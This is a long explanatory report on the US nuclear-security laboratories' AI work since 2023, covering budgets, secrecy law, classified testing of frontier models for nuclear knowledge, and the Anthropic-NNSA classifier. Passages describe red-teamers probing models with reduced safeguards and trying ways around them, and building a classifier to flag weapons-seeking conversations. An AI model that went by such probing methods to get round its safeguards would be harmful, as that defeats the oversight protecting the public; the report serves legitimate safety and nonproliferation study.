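# How the US nuclear-security laboratories have turned toward AI since 2023, and what it means for AI safety and nonproliferation work

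## The laboratories, their nuclear-security work and how it is paid for

The United States Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, which do research on subjects from particle physics to power grids. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design nuclear warheads and belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department. Since about 2023 the department and the NNSA have put supercomputers, staff and money into artificial intelligence. Some of this effort goes into checking whether AI models could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, and much of it goes into using AI for science, energy research and weapons work. The same laboratories also supply technical expertise for US efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. This raises the questions of whether the turn to AI has added capacity to make AI safer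 and whether it has taken money, people or computer time from nonproliferation work.

### What the NNSA and its laboratories do

Congress set up the NNSA in 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) lists its four missions: maintaining the warhead stockpile, nonproliferation, countering nuclear terrorism, and providing reactors for the Navy. Nonproliferation work means securing, removing and detecting nuclear and radioactive material, supporting international safeguards (the inspections that check whether states divert civil nuclear material to weapons), controlling exports, and doing the research that supports these tasks. Counterterrorism and emergency response are separate from nonproliferation but share its budget account.

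Los Alamos and Livermore have historically designed the nuclear part of every US warhead. Sandia designs the non-nuclear parts, such as the arming and firing components, and fits the whole weapon together. In October 2024 Los Alamos had about 12,800 permanent employees, Livermore about 8,600 and Sandia about 14,200. Hardly any of them are civil servants, because consortia of companies and universities run the three weapons laboratories under government contract. This arrangement dates from the 1940s. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), one reason for it was a widespread belief that inflexible federal rules made scientists hard to recruit and keep.

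The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, so the weapons laboratories assess the condition of the stockpile using computer simulations, laboratory experiments and old test data. They therefore own some of the most powerful computers in the country, and they already had machines, data and modelling staff when interest in AI rose. Nonproliferation work extends well beyond the three weapons laboratories. The programme that secures nuclear material abroad and catches smugglers operates through 11 national laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which explains the department's budget request.

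### Why the specialists are few

At the end of the 1980s, more than 115,000 people worked on developing and producing US nuclear weapons. In fiscal year 2023, the NNSA counted 62,465 people across its federal offices and contractor sites. The two counts may not cover the same jobs, and neither shows weapon designers separately. The 2023 count includes the staff of four production plants, so the number of people who could judge whether a written description of a bomb would work must be far smaller.

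The details of weapon design are secret, so ordinary universities cannot teach them. A newcomer needs a clearance, a job in the programme and then years of working with people who already know the subject. A physicist who was 30 when explosive testing stopped turned 64 in 2026.

Demand for these people has meanwhile risen. The NNSA plans to run seven warhead modernisation programmes at once in fiscal year 2027. That year, its counterterrorism office also wants to "develop and retain experts" in nuclear science who can evaluate frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) for nuclear and radiological knowledge. The agency itself is unclear about how many specialists it needs in total. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) that the NNSA had never fully assessed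 the cost of its future scientific and engineering workforce. The site contractors had estimated an extra $1.2 billion a year over 20 years, but NNSA officials considered the figures unreliable and postponed the analysis without setting a new date.

### Restricted Data

Most government secrets begin as open information that an official then classifies. Nuclear weapons information works the other way round. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, the compiled rules of federal agencies, Restricted Data covers all data on:

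- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. New information that fits the definition counts as secret until the department's Director of Classification decides otherwise. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

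The doctrine can apply to people who never saw a secret document. In 1979 a journalist, Howard Morland, used interviews and public material to piece together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued his magazine, *The Progressive*, and won a preliminary injunction against publication, arguing that the danger came from bringing the concepts together for the first time. When people in the United States generate information outside a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing whether it is Restricted Data. That requirement fits a little awkwardly with the idea that such information is secret from birth.

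Now suppose an AI company wants to find out whether its model can explain a working weapon design. It needs questions whose correct answers are secret, and it needs somebody to mark the replies. Both are out of its reach:

- The department can give private parties permits for access to some Restricted Data, but the permit rules in the Code of Federal Regulations leave out everything on the design, manufacture or use of weapons.
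- Hiring a retired designer does not help. Under *42 USC 2277*, a section of the U.S. Code, current and former employees of the government and its contractors may not knowingly pass Restricted Data to anyone without authorisation.
- Even a nod is a problem. People with access must not, under the Code of Federal Regulations, confirm the technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data that they come across in open literature. A specialist who told the company "that answer is right" would be giving away the same kind of confirmation.

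Under 42 USC 2274, anyone who discloses the data with intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage faces up to life imprisonment.

Private firms can still work on nuclear weapons under government contract, as Bechtel and Honeywell do in helping to run weapons sites. But a company cannot lawfully test its model against secret weapons knowledge on its own. It can ask the model questions from open physics and have outside scientists assess the answers, but those tests don't cover the most dangerous material. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the sensitivity of weapons knowledge as its reason for working with the NNSA.

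Developers may also face legal risk. Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model's output could count as Restricted Data even if the model assembled it from public sources. They think the parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, might count too. Their case rests largely on an analogy with the *Progressive* injunction, which does not bind other courts, so it is better read as a warning than as settled law. It is easier to accept their practical complaint that a handful of large companies can talk to the government informally, while smaller developers have no clear process to follow.

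### How money reaches a laboratory

Each year the President sends Congress a budget request for the coming fiscal year, which runs from October to September. Congress then passes a defence authorisation act, which sets out what the NNSA may do and how much it may receive, and an energy and water appropriations act, which provides the money. The amount in the appropriations act is the "enacted" figure, and it can differ a good deal from the request. NNSA programme offices pass the money to the laboratories, where the contractors use it to pay staff and buy equipment.

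Three accounts matter most for AI and nonproliferation, and Congress votes on each separately:

| Account | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Weapons Activities | Designing, making and maintaining warheads, including most of the weapons laboratories' supercomputing |
| Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation | Nonproliferation work, and also nuclear counterterrorism and emergency response |
| Office of Science | Open research, mostly at the other laboratories, and the large computers that serve it |

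For fiscal year 2026, Congress provided far more for Weapons Activities ($20.4 billion) than for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation ($2.4 billion), according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

An agency may spend an appropriation only on the purpose for which Congress voted it, and it needs legal authority to transfer money between accounts. An official therefore could not simply pay for an AI supercomputer out of nonproliferation money. Transfers do happen, but they leave a record in budget documents. For example, a footnote in the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview FY 2027 Congressional Justification* records a mandated transfer of $96.7 million in fiscal year 2026 to the department's Office of Nuclear Energy to run a test reactor.

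The protection is weaker than it looks. Congress fills all of these accounts from one bill with a limited total, so a large rise in one can leave less for another when members settle the figures. The rules are also looser for moving money between programmes within an account, which is called "reprogramming". The department can make small shifts itself and normally takes larger ones to the appropriations committees. Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation holds both the programmes that secure nuclear material and Nuclear Threat Science, the counterterrorism subprogramme that leads the NNSA's work on how AI changes nuclear threats. The account's total can therefore stay level while nonproliferation work shrinks.

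Some laboratory work never has its own line in these accounts. Other federal agencies and private companies pay the laboratories for particular projects. The laboratories also choose some research themselves, under a program. The Department of Energy reports on that program to Congress, most recently in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). An AI project can begin by either route before Congress appropriates money specifically for it.

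Staff time moves far more easily than money. A laboratory physicist may work on safeguards for one sponsor and on AI evaluation for another, charging hours to each. Her manager can give her more AI work without a vote in Congress or a change in the size of any account. Her safeguards work is then delayed or passed to someone with less experience, but published budgets would not show the change. Machine time is harder to move than staff time but easier than money, since the programme that paid for a computer usually has first claim on it and the laboratory can share out what is left.

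### AI safety and AI use

AI safety capacity means the people, methods, facilities and money for finding and reducing the dangers of AI systems. Much of the laboratories' AI work has another purpose, even when it concerns national security. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Sandia researchers building AI tools for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control, and Los Alamos running OpenAI's reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer. GAO's auditors count AI among the computing methods that the NNSA uses to design and certify warheads. These projects use AI and may be valuable, but they do not make it safer unless they also produce something like a new method for catching a model's errors.

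Livermore's work to track proliferation with advanced computing also falls on the "use" side. Where AI helps with that work, it advances nonproliferation but not AI safety. The clearest safety work in the department's plans for fiscal year 2027 is evaluating frontier models for nuclear and radiological knowledge.

Export control is harder to classify because it can involve work on AI that neither tests a model nor uses one. The Nonproliferation and Arms Control programme also protects American AI and semiconductor technology from foreign competitors, and any day its staff spend on AI chips leaves them less time to review centrifuge parts.

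### A test for crowding out

Crowding out is a loss of nonproliferation work that happened because its money, staff or machine time went to AI, and that would not have happened otherwise. To show it, one has to answer five questions, and to answer them separately for money, for staff time and for machine time:

1. Did nonproliferation work fall?
2. Did AI work rise?
3. Did both draw on the same resource?
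4. What reason did the people in charge give?
5. What would probably have happened without the AI work?

A nonproliferation budget can fall while an AI budget rises without resources moving from one to the other. The NNSA's plutonium disposal project is an example. A nonproliferation programme was going to dilute and bury surplus weapons plutonium until an executive order halted the plan in May 2025. The NNSA now wants to give the project's equipment to a plant that will make plutonium cores for new warheads. Nonproliferation work fell as AI spending rose, but AI spending had no visible part in the decision.

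Official reasons for budget cuts are evidence, but agencies seldom volunteer that they cut one programme to fund another, so it helps when a reason can be checked. The NNSA says it proposed cutting its programme for securing nuclear material because money from the year before was still unspent. Later budgets will show whether the funding comes back.

The fifth question always calls for judgement. AI jobs that ran while a computer would otherwise have been idle displaced nothing. If a specialist was about to retire but stayed on because AI evaluation interested her, the laboratory gained a person. The government publishes detailed budgets but very little about how laboratory staff divide their time, so a finding that no money moved is much firmer than a finding that no staff time did.

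Three invented cases show how the answers can fall.

New funding for AI testing can add capacity without taking resources from nonproliferation work. For example, Congress could vote an extra $5 million for testing AI models, and a laboratory could hire six physicists from outside the nonproliferation programme to write secret test questions on weapon design. The laboratory's safeguards group would keep its budget, staff and computer hours.

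In a hypothetical case of **crowding out**, a laboratory lends four of its ten export-licence reviewers to an urgent AI project for a year. Completed reviews drop from 1,000 to 650, although the review budget is unchanged. The manager says in writing that the AI deadline came first, and no other cut was expected.

The same work can serve both AI safety and nonproliferation. Suppose two enrichment specialists spend three months testing whether an AI model can help a buyer evade controls on centrifuge parts. The developer uses their results to block the dangerous answers. The specialists also find two substitute materials missing from the control list, and export officials add them.

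## Federal testing of AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge

Only the government can check an AI model against secret weapons data. Since 2023 the White House has twice ordered work on this testing and cancelled both orders. The NNSA still plans to test models, but since June 2026 no public order has required it to.

### Two orders, both cancelled

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 required the Energy Secretary to develop tools for judging whether a model's output could create nuclear, proliferation, chemical or biological hazards. It also required NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, to coordinate with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to ensure that environments for more general testing were available. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research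 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

By then a second document had set out the nuclear work in much more detail. In a national security memorandum of October 24, 2024, known as NSM-25, the White House divided the testing of frontier models between two departments. The AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological, chemical and other risks. Nuclear risk went to the Department of Energy, acting mainly through the NNSA. The department had three deadlines, which fall on these dates if one counts from the day of the memorandum:

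| Deadline | What the Department of Energy had to do |
|---|---|
| 120 days (February 21, 2025) | Seek to develop the capability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risk, including with Restricted Data |
| 180 days (April 22, 2025) | Complete first evaluations of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after the NNSA received it |
| 270 days (July 21, 2025), then every year | Send the President an assessment of the findings, any corrective action needed and the adequacy of the test methods |

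All three dates fell after the change of president. NSM-25 stayed in force until June 2026, so the Trump administration inherited the duties. Only one yearly assessment came due before they lapsed, and the memorandum did not require a public version. The first duty was loosely worded, since the department only had to "seek to develop" the capability.

NSM-25 covered far more than safety. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) lists seven tasks that the memorandum gave the department. Two concern testing models for danger, and most of the others concern building AI facilities, speeding up permits for them and hiring people to put AI to use.

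### TRAINS and the change to CAISI

The Energy and Commerce departments signed a memorandum of understanding earlier in 2024, before NSM-25 appeared, to work together on safety research and testing advanced models. They made it public that October in the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

On November 20, 2024, the AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which NIST (2024) presented as a way to carry out NSM-25. Its subjects included nuclear and radiological security and cyber, chemical and biological risks. The Department of Energy (2024) listed experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, itself a member, reported that ten national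 laboratories joined (PNNL, 2024). The announcements give no staff numbers or budget, so an outsider cannot tell how much laboratory time the taskforce uses.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. CAISI still evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

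The AI Action Plan of July 2025 followed the same pattern. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a plan to win a race with China by removing regulation. The plan still provided for testing, led by CAISI with help from agencies that have expertise in fields such as nuclear and radiological weapons. This allowed the NNSA to take part but gave it no deadline.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the agreements allow testing in classified environments, and developers supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations. CIO Dive reported that NIST later took down its announcement of the new agreements.

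The stated focus was again cyber, biological and chemical risks. Leaving out nuclear weapons made sense while NSM-25 assigned that risk to the Department of Energy.

### What changed in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The order gives the government 30 days to examine a new model and calls for a classified benchmarking process that measures only cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's list of agencies with tasks under the order does not include the Department of Energy.

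Three days later came the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The public text does not repeat the duty to test models for nuclear and radiological risk. It gives the Energy Secretary other work:

- applying AI to national security missions through the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for AI in research;
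- forming partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced AI from theft, which may include joint red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or do harm);
- helping to plan secure computing facilities and an "AI test range";
- setting up exchanges of data and models with the military and the intelligence agencies.

The red teaming and the test range could both serve nuclear evaluations, but the memorandum does not connect either one to that work. The nuclear duty may have moved to a classified annex, which was due within 90 days of the memorandum, by September 3, 2026.

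The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military depend on single vendors. Neither criticism concerns testing AI models for nuclear knowledge, so the duty to test may have disappeared with the rest of the document rather than because somebody objected to the testing.

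The public rules on testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge became weaker, because the only detailed instruction disappeared. Klare reads the two June directives as a turn towards caution, which is fair for the cyber provisions but not for nuclear testing of models.

The NNSA can keep testing models without an instruction to do so, using money that Congress provides for assessing nuclear threats. CAISI's agreements with developers do not depend on NSM-25, and TRAINS was still evaluating models for CAISI in May 2026. The deadline for testing each new model and the yearly report to the President have disappeared from public view.

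Later steps in 2026 did not fill the gap. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord under which independent auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. President Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. The four leaders named in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* come from intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, none from the Department of Energy. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the group has 120 days to recommend the government's role, so it could still assign testing for nuclear weapons knowledge to someone.

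### How a classified evaluation works

No public account describes an NNSA evaluation from start to finish, but NSM-25 set out most of the parts. Each is needed because of the secrecy rules.

The developer first has to give the government access to the model voluntarily. This requires a legal agreement because the model's parameters are among the company's most valuable secrets. The White House told the department to prepare "technical and legal tooling" for moving government, open-weight and proprietary models quickly and securely to its test facilities. The testers also want a version with fewer safeguards, because refusals would hide how much weapons information a thief or a determined user could extract.

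Evaluators then need somewhere to host the model. They cannot use an ordinary commercial service because both the questions and the answers may contain Restricted Data. The model must run either on a classified government computer or in an environment that the company's cloud provider builds and the government approves for secret data. In 2026 the NNSA authorised its first cloud environment for secret and Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The environment is meant to support the Genesis Mission, and the agency has not said that it will run evaluations there.

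The questioning takes two forms. In the first, automated evaluations ask each model the same set of questions and score the answers, so that models can be compared. NSM-25 called for regular updates to these sets, since old questions soon become too easy for new models. In the second, human red-teamers hold long conversations with the model, follow up promising answers and try different ways around its safeguards. The department also had to test models after fine-tuning (extra training on selected material) where this might improve their performance. Such testing matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

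Evaluators then have to decide how much the model adds. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a physics graduate with a library and a search engine can answer 66 of those 70 in a week. The evaluators would check whether the other four answers include anything secret, and how much time the model saves on the 66. They would also consider the 30 wrong answers, because a novice who cannot tell good advice from bad may lose months to a plausible mistake. NSM-25 asked whether models "generate or exacerbate" nuclear risk, and judging whether they exacerbate it requires a comparison of this kind. The memorandum did not prescribe one, and the NNSA has not published the baseline it uses.

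Reporting the results is the most awkward step. Under NSM-25, agencies had to share them with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to the protection of classified information. The institute was the main channel for telling a developer that its model could seriously harm public safety. But evaluators may not confirm to engineers without security clearances that a particular answer was correct. These engineers can learn that a subject area is a problem or that a safeguard failed, but they have to fix the problem without seeing the worst examples. Giving some company staff clearances eases this, but they must keep the details from most of their colleagues.

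### What Nuclear Threat Science plans to do

The NNSA's Nuclear Threat Science subprogramme is responsible for this work. Its main job is to understand and defeat nuclear threat devices, such as improvised bombs and stolen foreign weapons. According to the Department of Energy's fiscal year 2027 budget justification, the subprogramme draws on five national laboratories, classified computers, and technical exchanges with Britain and France.

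In its budget justification, the NNSA requests money for three kinds of AI work, including the evaluation of frontier models by nuclear experts. The phrase "knowledge, capabilities, and implications" appears in both the justification and NSM-25, which suggests that the NNSA meant to continue the memorandum's evaluations under a new administration. But the agency's head, Brandon Williams, was already presenting the request to Congress in April 2026, six weeks before the White House rescinded NSM-25, so the request cannot show how the NNSA responded to the rescission.

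The second is a "comprehensive and scalable framework" for assessing how advances in AI, together with digital security threats, improve adversaries' nuclear capabilities. It would have to cover more than what a single model knows, for instance what happens when an adversary steals a model or trains its own.

The third is the most specific. The subprogramme wants to examine whether AI tools can undermine current information security standards, and the department's example is AI tools "coupled with open-source codes". In nuclear physics, a code usually means a simulation program. Published codes can calculate how neutrons move through a material or how a metal behaves under shock, but setting them up and noticing when a result is nonsense takes training. An AI agent that could do both would give its user a capability that question-and-answer tests don't measure. It might also help someone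 use public physics to work out a result that the government treats as secret.

These plans would add AI safety capacity if Congress funds them. The Senate's version of the 2027 funding bill was still a committee draft, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. The department's explanation of the planned increase also gives no separate figure for AI, which shares the subprogramme with reactor assessments, materials experiments and studies of weapon designs. *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), given to a House subcommittee, mentions AI only briefly, in a sentence about technical assessments for the Pentagon and other agencies. The budget shows that AI evaluation is part of the NNSA's work, but not how many people do it.

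The people who test AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge are likely to be the same specialists who assess foreign weapons and improvised devices. A shortage of evaluators would therefore probably affect counterterrorism and counterproliferation work first, and nonproliferation work only if its experts had to help out.

### Who takes part and what they disclose

Anthropic's nuclear-knowledge testing with the NNSA is the best documented of any developer's, because the company has written about it. All five companies with CAISI agreements have accepted that classified testing is possible, but the published descriptions do not show that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI or xAI has sent a model to the NNSA under those agreements.

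Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, describing its abilities and the safety tests it went through. Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to nuclear risk in their 2025 cards. In the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that it did not evaluate nuclear and radiological risk internally and relied on the NNSA. The NNSA gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic did not publish the results. In cards from early that year, OpenAI reported scores on nuclear and radiological questions written entirely from unclassified material, and acknowledged that this limited what the tests could show.

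OpenAI published scores, but its questions avoided the most dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's readers had some reassurance that people with the right clearances had examined the model, but they weren't told how it performed. In April 2025 OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risk from the dangers it tracks most closely to a list of subjects for further research. Companies can therefore differ on how much attention the problem deserves, and no public federal standard settles the question.

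Secrecy covers basic facts about the testing as well as the weapons physics. Neither the NNSA nor CAISI has published its nuclear test questions, any model's scores or the threshold at which a result would be unacceptable. They also have not published the names of most tested models, the number of evaluations, their cost or the staff hours they took. Some of this has to stay secret, but disclosing the number of models tested in a year seems unlikely to help anyone build a nuclear weapon. The Congressional Research Service similarly criticizes NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for not providing for public transparency on testing and not including every frontier developer.

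Because participation is voluntary, it also depends on good relations between the companies and the government. In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on the military use of Claude, and Klare reports that the defence secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk". Under NSPM-11, agencies must now end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The White House allowed exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", so an agency could keep testing a company's models after it had stopped buying from the company, provided the company agreed.

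### Knowledge or material

The value of this testing depends on what stops people from building nuclear weapons. Sceptics say the obstacle is material, because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium and a chatbot can supply neither. The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb with about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or with highly enriched uranium containing about 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Williams told Congress that the NNSA had removed or confirmed the disposal of 7,347 kilograms of weapons-usable material, enough for several hundred weapons, and it is hard to imagine an AI safeguard having so direct an effect.

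The sceptics have some historical support. For its Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, Livermore asked young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from open sources. Within about three years they had produced a plutonium implosion design that the laboratory considered credible. If a tiny team could do that in the 1960s, secret design knowledge was never much of a barrier to capable people. An AI model might save such a team some time, but the team would still need to obtain plutonium.

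The experiment stopped at a paper design, however, so its physicists did not have to cast plutonium, make explosives fit together precisely or find out why a component had failed. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that much of this work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. An AI model that learned from text may lack that skill because the text doesn't convey it. But a model that looks at photographs and test data and suggests what went wrong could replace part of an apprenticeship.

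The stronger reply to the sceptics is that AI might make weapons-usable material easier to produce. Anyone who can't steal or buy the material has to make it, which means solving a long series of technical problems. A state that wants to enrich uranium needs centrifuge rotors that survive at high speed, suppliers who don't ask what their parts are for, and engineers who can keep thousands of machines running. If AI helped with those tasks, the material would become less scarce. The Department of Energy takes this view, warning that AI could lower the barriers to proliferation, help states conceal their efforts and open new routes to a weapon. The warning appears in a funding request, and the department gives no measurements to support it. Williams also spoke of "lower barriers to nuclear material and expertise acquisition", but he was describing the security environment in general and did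 not blame AI.

Simple arithmetic shows where the two sides differ. Let *m* be the chance that a group obtains enough material, and *b* the chance that it then builds a working device. Its chance of success is *m* × *b*. With invented values of 1 in 1,000 for *m* and 20% for *b*, the result is 1 in 5,000. If AI advice raises *b* to 40%, the chance of success doubles to 1 in 2,500, even though material is as scarce as before. If *b* was already 90%, perfect advice could raise the group's chance of success by only about a ninth. If AI raises *m*, the chance of success rises in proportion, whatever the value of *b*.

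So knowledge still matters when material is scarce, though sceptics sometimes imply otherwise. They have a stronger case when they say that for a small terrorist group *m* is tiny and AI does little to change it. The case for testing is better for a state with money, factories and some engineers but no weapons programme. Established nuclear powers have less to gain from AI, since they already employ people who know the answers. If this is right, a test that covers only bomb design focuses on an area where open sources were already good. Enrichment, reprocessing, procurement and running simulation codes deserve at least as much attention, and Nuclear Threat Science's plans partly address this.

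Regardless of this dispute, testing can also help the government protect secret weapons information. NSM-25 asked the department to recommend any action needed to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data. The government would want to know if a commercial model could reproduce secret design information even if none of the model's users had any plutonium, because other nuclear states might learn from it.

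### Proposals to test more at the Department of Energy

Some members of Congress want the department to test AI models for much more than nuclear knowledge. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at the Department of Energy to run standardised and classified tests for dangers such as losing control of an AI system or an adversary using one as a weapon. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over information on request. They could not release a model without complying, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for violations.

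All the testing so far has been voluntary. Under the bill, a company could no longer refuse because it disliked the terms or had quarrelled with the government. When President Trump signed his order on voluntary cyber reviews in June 2026, Hawley supported it but told Roll Call (2026) that he "would go farther" and make reporting and monitoring mandatory through his bill. Congress had not passed the bill by then. If it is still pending when the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

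There are good reasons to choose the Department of Energy to run the tests. It already has large computers, classified facilities and staff with clearances, and it is the only civilian department that could test for knowledge of nuclear weapons design without asking another agency for the secrets. The main reason against is that much of the government's experience in testing frontier models is at CAISI. Davis Wright Tremaine expects CAISI to play a meaningful part in future reviews because of the expertise concentrated there. The department is also an enthusiastic user of AI and a partner of the companies whose models it would judge, which could make it reluctant to delay a release. And if it had to test every large model, developers would set the pace of the work, while the number of nuclear specialists grows slowly. Without new staff, this requirement would be the most likely way for AI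 testing to take people from other nuclear security work.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies together define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would be modelled on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. They would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them. Independent examiners inside the companies would then check the safeguards. The laboratories would use their nuclear knowledge to help set the levels without having to inspect every product.

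Meanwhile, the department has begun some wider testing without a new law. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which Livermore and the department's energy-security office built. Utilities, grid operators, vendors and laboratories can upload a model, attack it and measure how easily it leaks information or can be manipulated. The testbed adds to AI safety capacity at a weapons laboratory, but it does not test models for weapons knowledge. Because it serves the energy sector and works on uploaded models, it has no obvious need for nuclear weapons experts.

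## Anthropic and the NNSA: a classifier for nuclear conversations

NNSA staff spent about a year testing Claude models by questioning them in a classified setting, then helped Anthropic build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. It is meant to flag conversations in which somebody may be trying to develop a nuclear weapon. Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025, when it was already running on part of Claude's traffic. Six months later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and it is unclear what became of the partnership.

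### A year of red teaming

The partnership began in April 2024, six months before the White House told the NNSA to test frontier models, so both sides entered it by choice. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to work with the NNSA and the national laboratories to evaluate a model in a top secret environment. The first model was Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the pilot programme was due to run until February 2025 and also let the NNSA test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Amazon Web Services, already an Anthropic partner, helped prepare Claude for government use.

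The NNSA's experts tried to get the models to give information that would help someone misuse nuclear technology, especially to build a weapon. Anthropic did not disclose what they found, but it told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

Wendin Smith, who spoke for the NNSA about the pilot, led its counterterrorism and counterproliferation work. This suggests that the pilot drew mainly on specialists in nuclear threats and less on nonproliferation staff, but the evidence is weak because the national laboratories also took part.

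In February 2025 Anthropic joined the Department of Energy's "1,000 Scientist AI Jam", where laboratory scientists tried Claude on problems from their own research. Anthropic presented the event as an expansion of its relationship with the department "beyond security testing". From then on, the company supplied the department with AI both to test for dangers and to use in its work.

### How the two sides built the classifier

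The NNSA could not give Anthropic's engineers secret weapons information, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations. The method they settled on, as Anthropic describes it, had six steps:

1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year.
2. Drawing on that experience, the NNSA wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators. These are signs that separate a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it.
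3. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that works in real time, much as a spam filter does on email.
4. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some harmless.
5. Anthropic ran the synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that they matched the expected labels.
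6. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published the list, so this example is invented. A student asks why power reactors use low-enriched uranium, which is a textbook question. Another user asks how to run a hall of centrifuges without the electricity bill revealing it. Neither enrichment nor electricity is a suspicious topic on its own, but an expert would immediately notice that the second user wants to hide an enrichment plant.

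The method avoids breaking the ban on confirming answers about weapons to people without clearances. When NNSA specialists check a label, they confirm only that a question is worrying, not whether any answer to it would work. Some information still passes to the company, since anyone who sees enough labels can learn roughly which questions government experts consider worrying. The NNSA evidently considered this acceptable.

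Anthropic wrote that bridging the gap between a national security agency and a private company was harder than the technical work. That is plausible, because spam filters and content classifiers are old technology. The company didn't know which nuclear questions matter, and the NNSA could provide that knowledge as a list.

The list, the classifier and the experience of building them add to AI safety capacity. How much of specialists' time they took is unknown. If an expert spent five minutes on each of 300 prompts, one round of label checking would take 25 hours. The year of red teaming must have taken far more, but the published description would fit either two people working part-time or a team of a dozen. Nothing in the public record shows that nonproliferation work suffered, but the record is too thin to rule it out.

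### What the test results show

Anthropic reported three figures from its preliminary test on synthetic prompts:

- the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts;
- it flagged none of the harmless ones, so it had no false positives;
- 96.2% of all its labels were correct.

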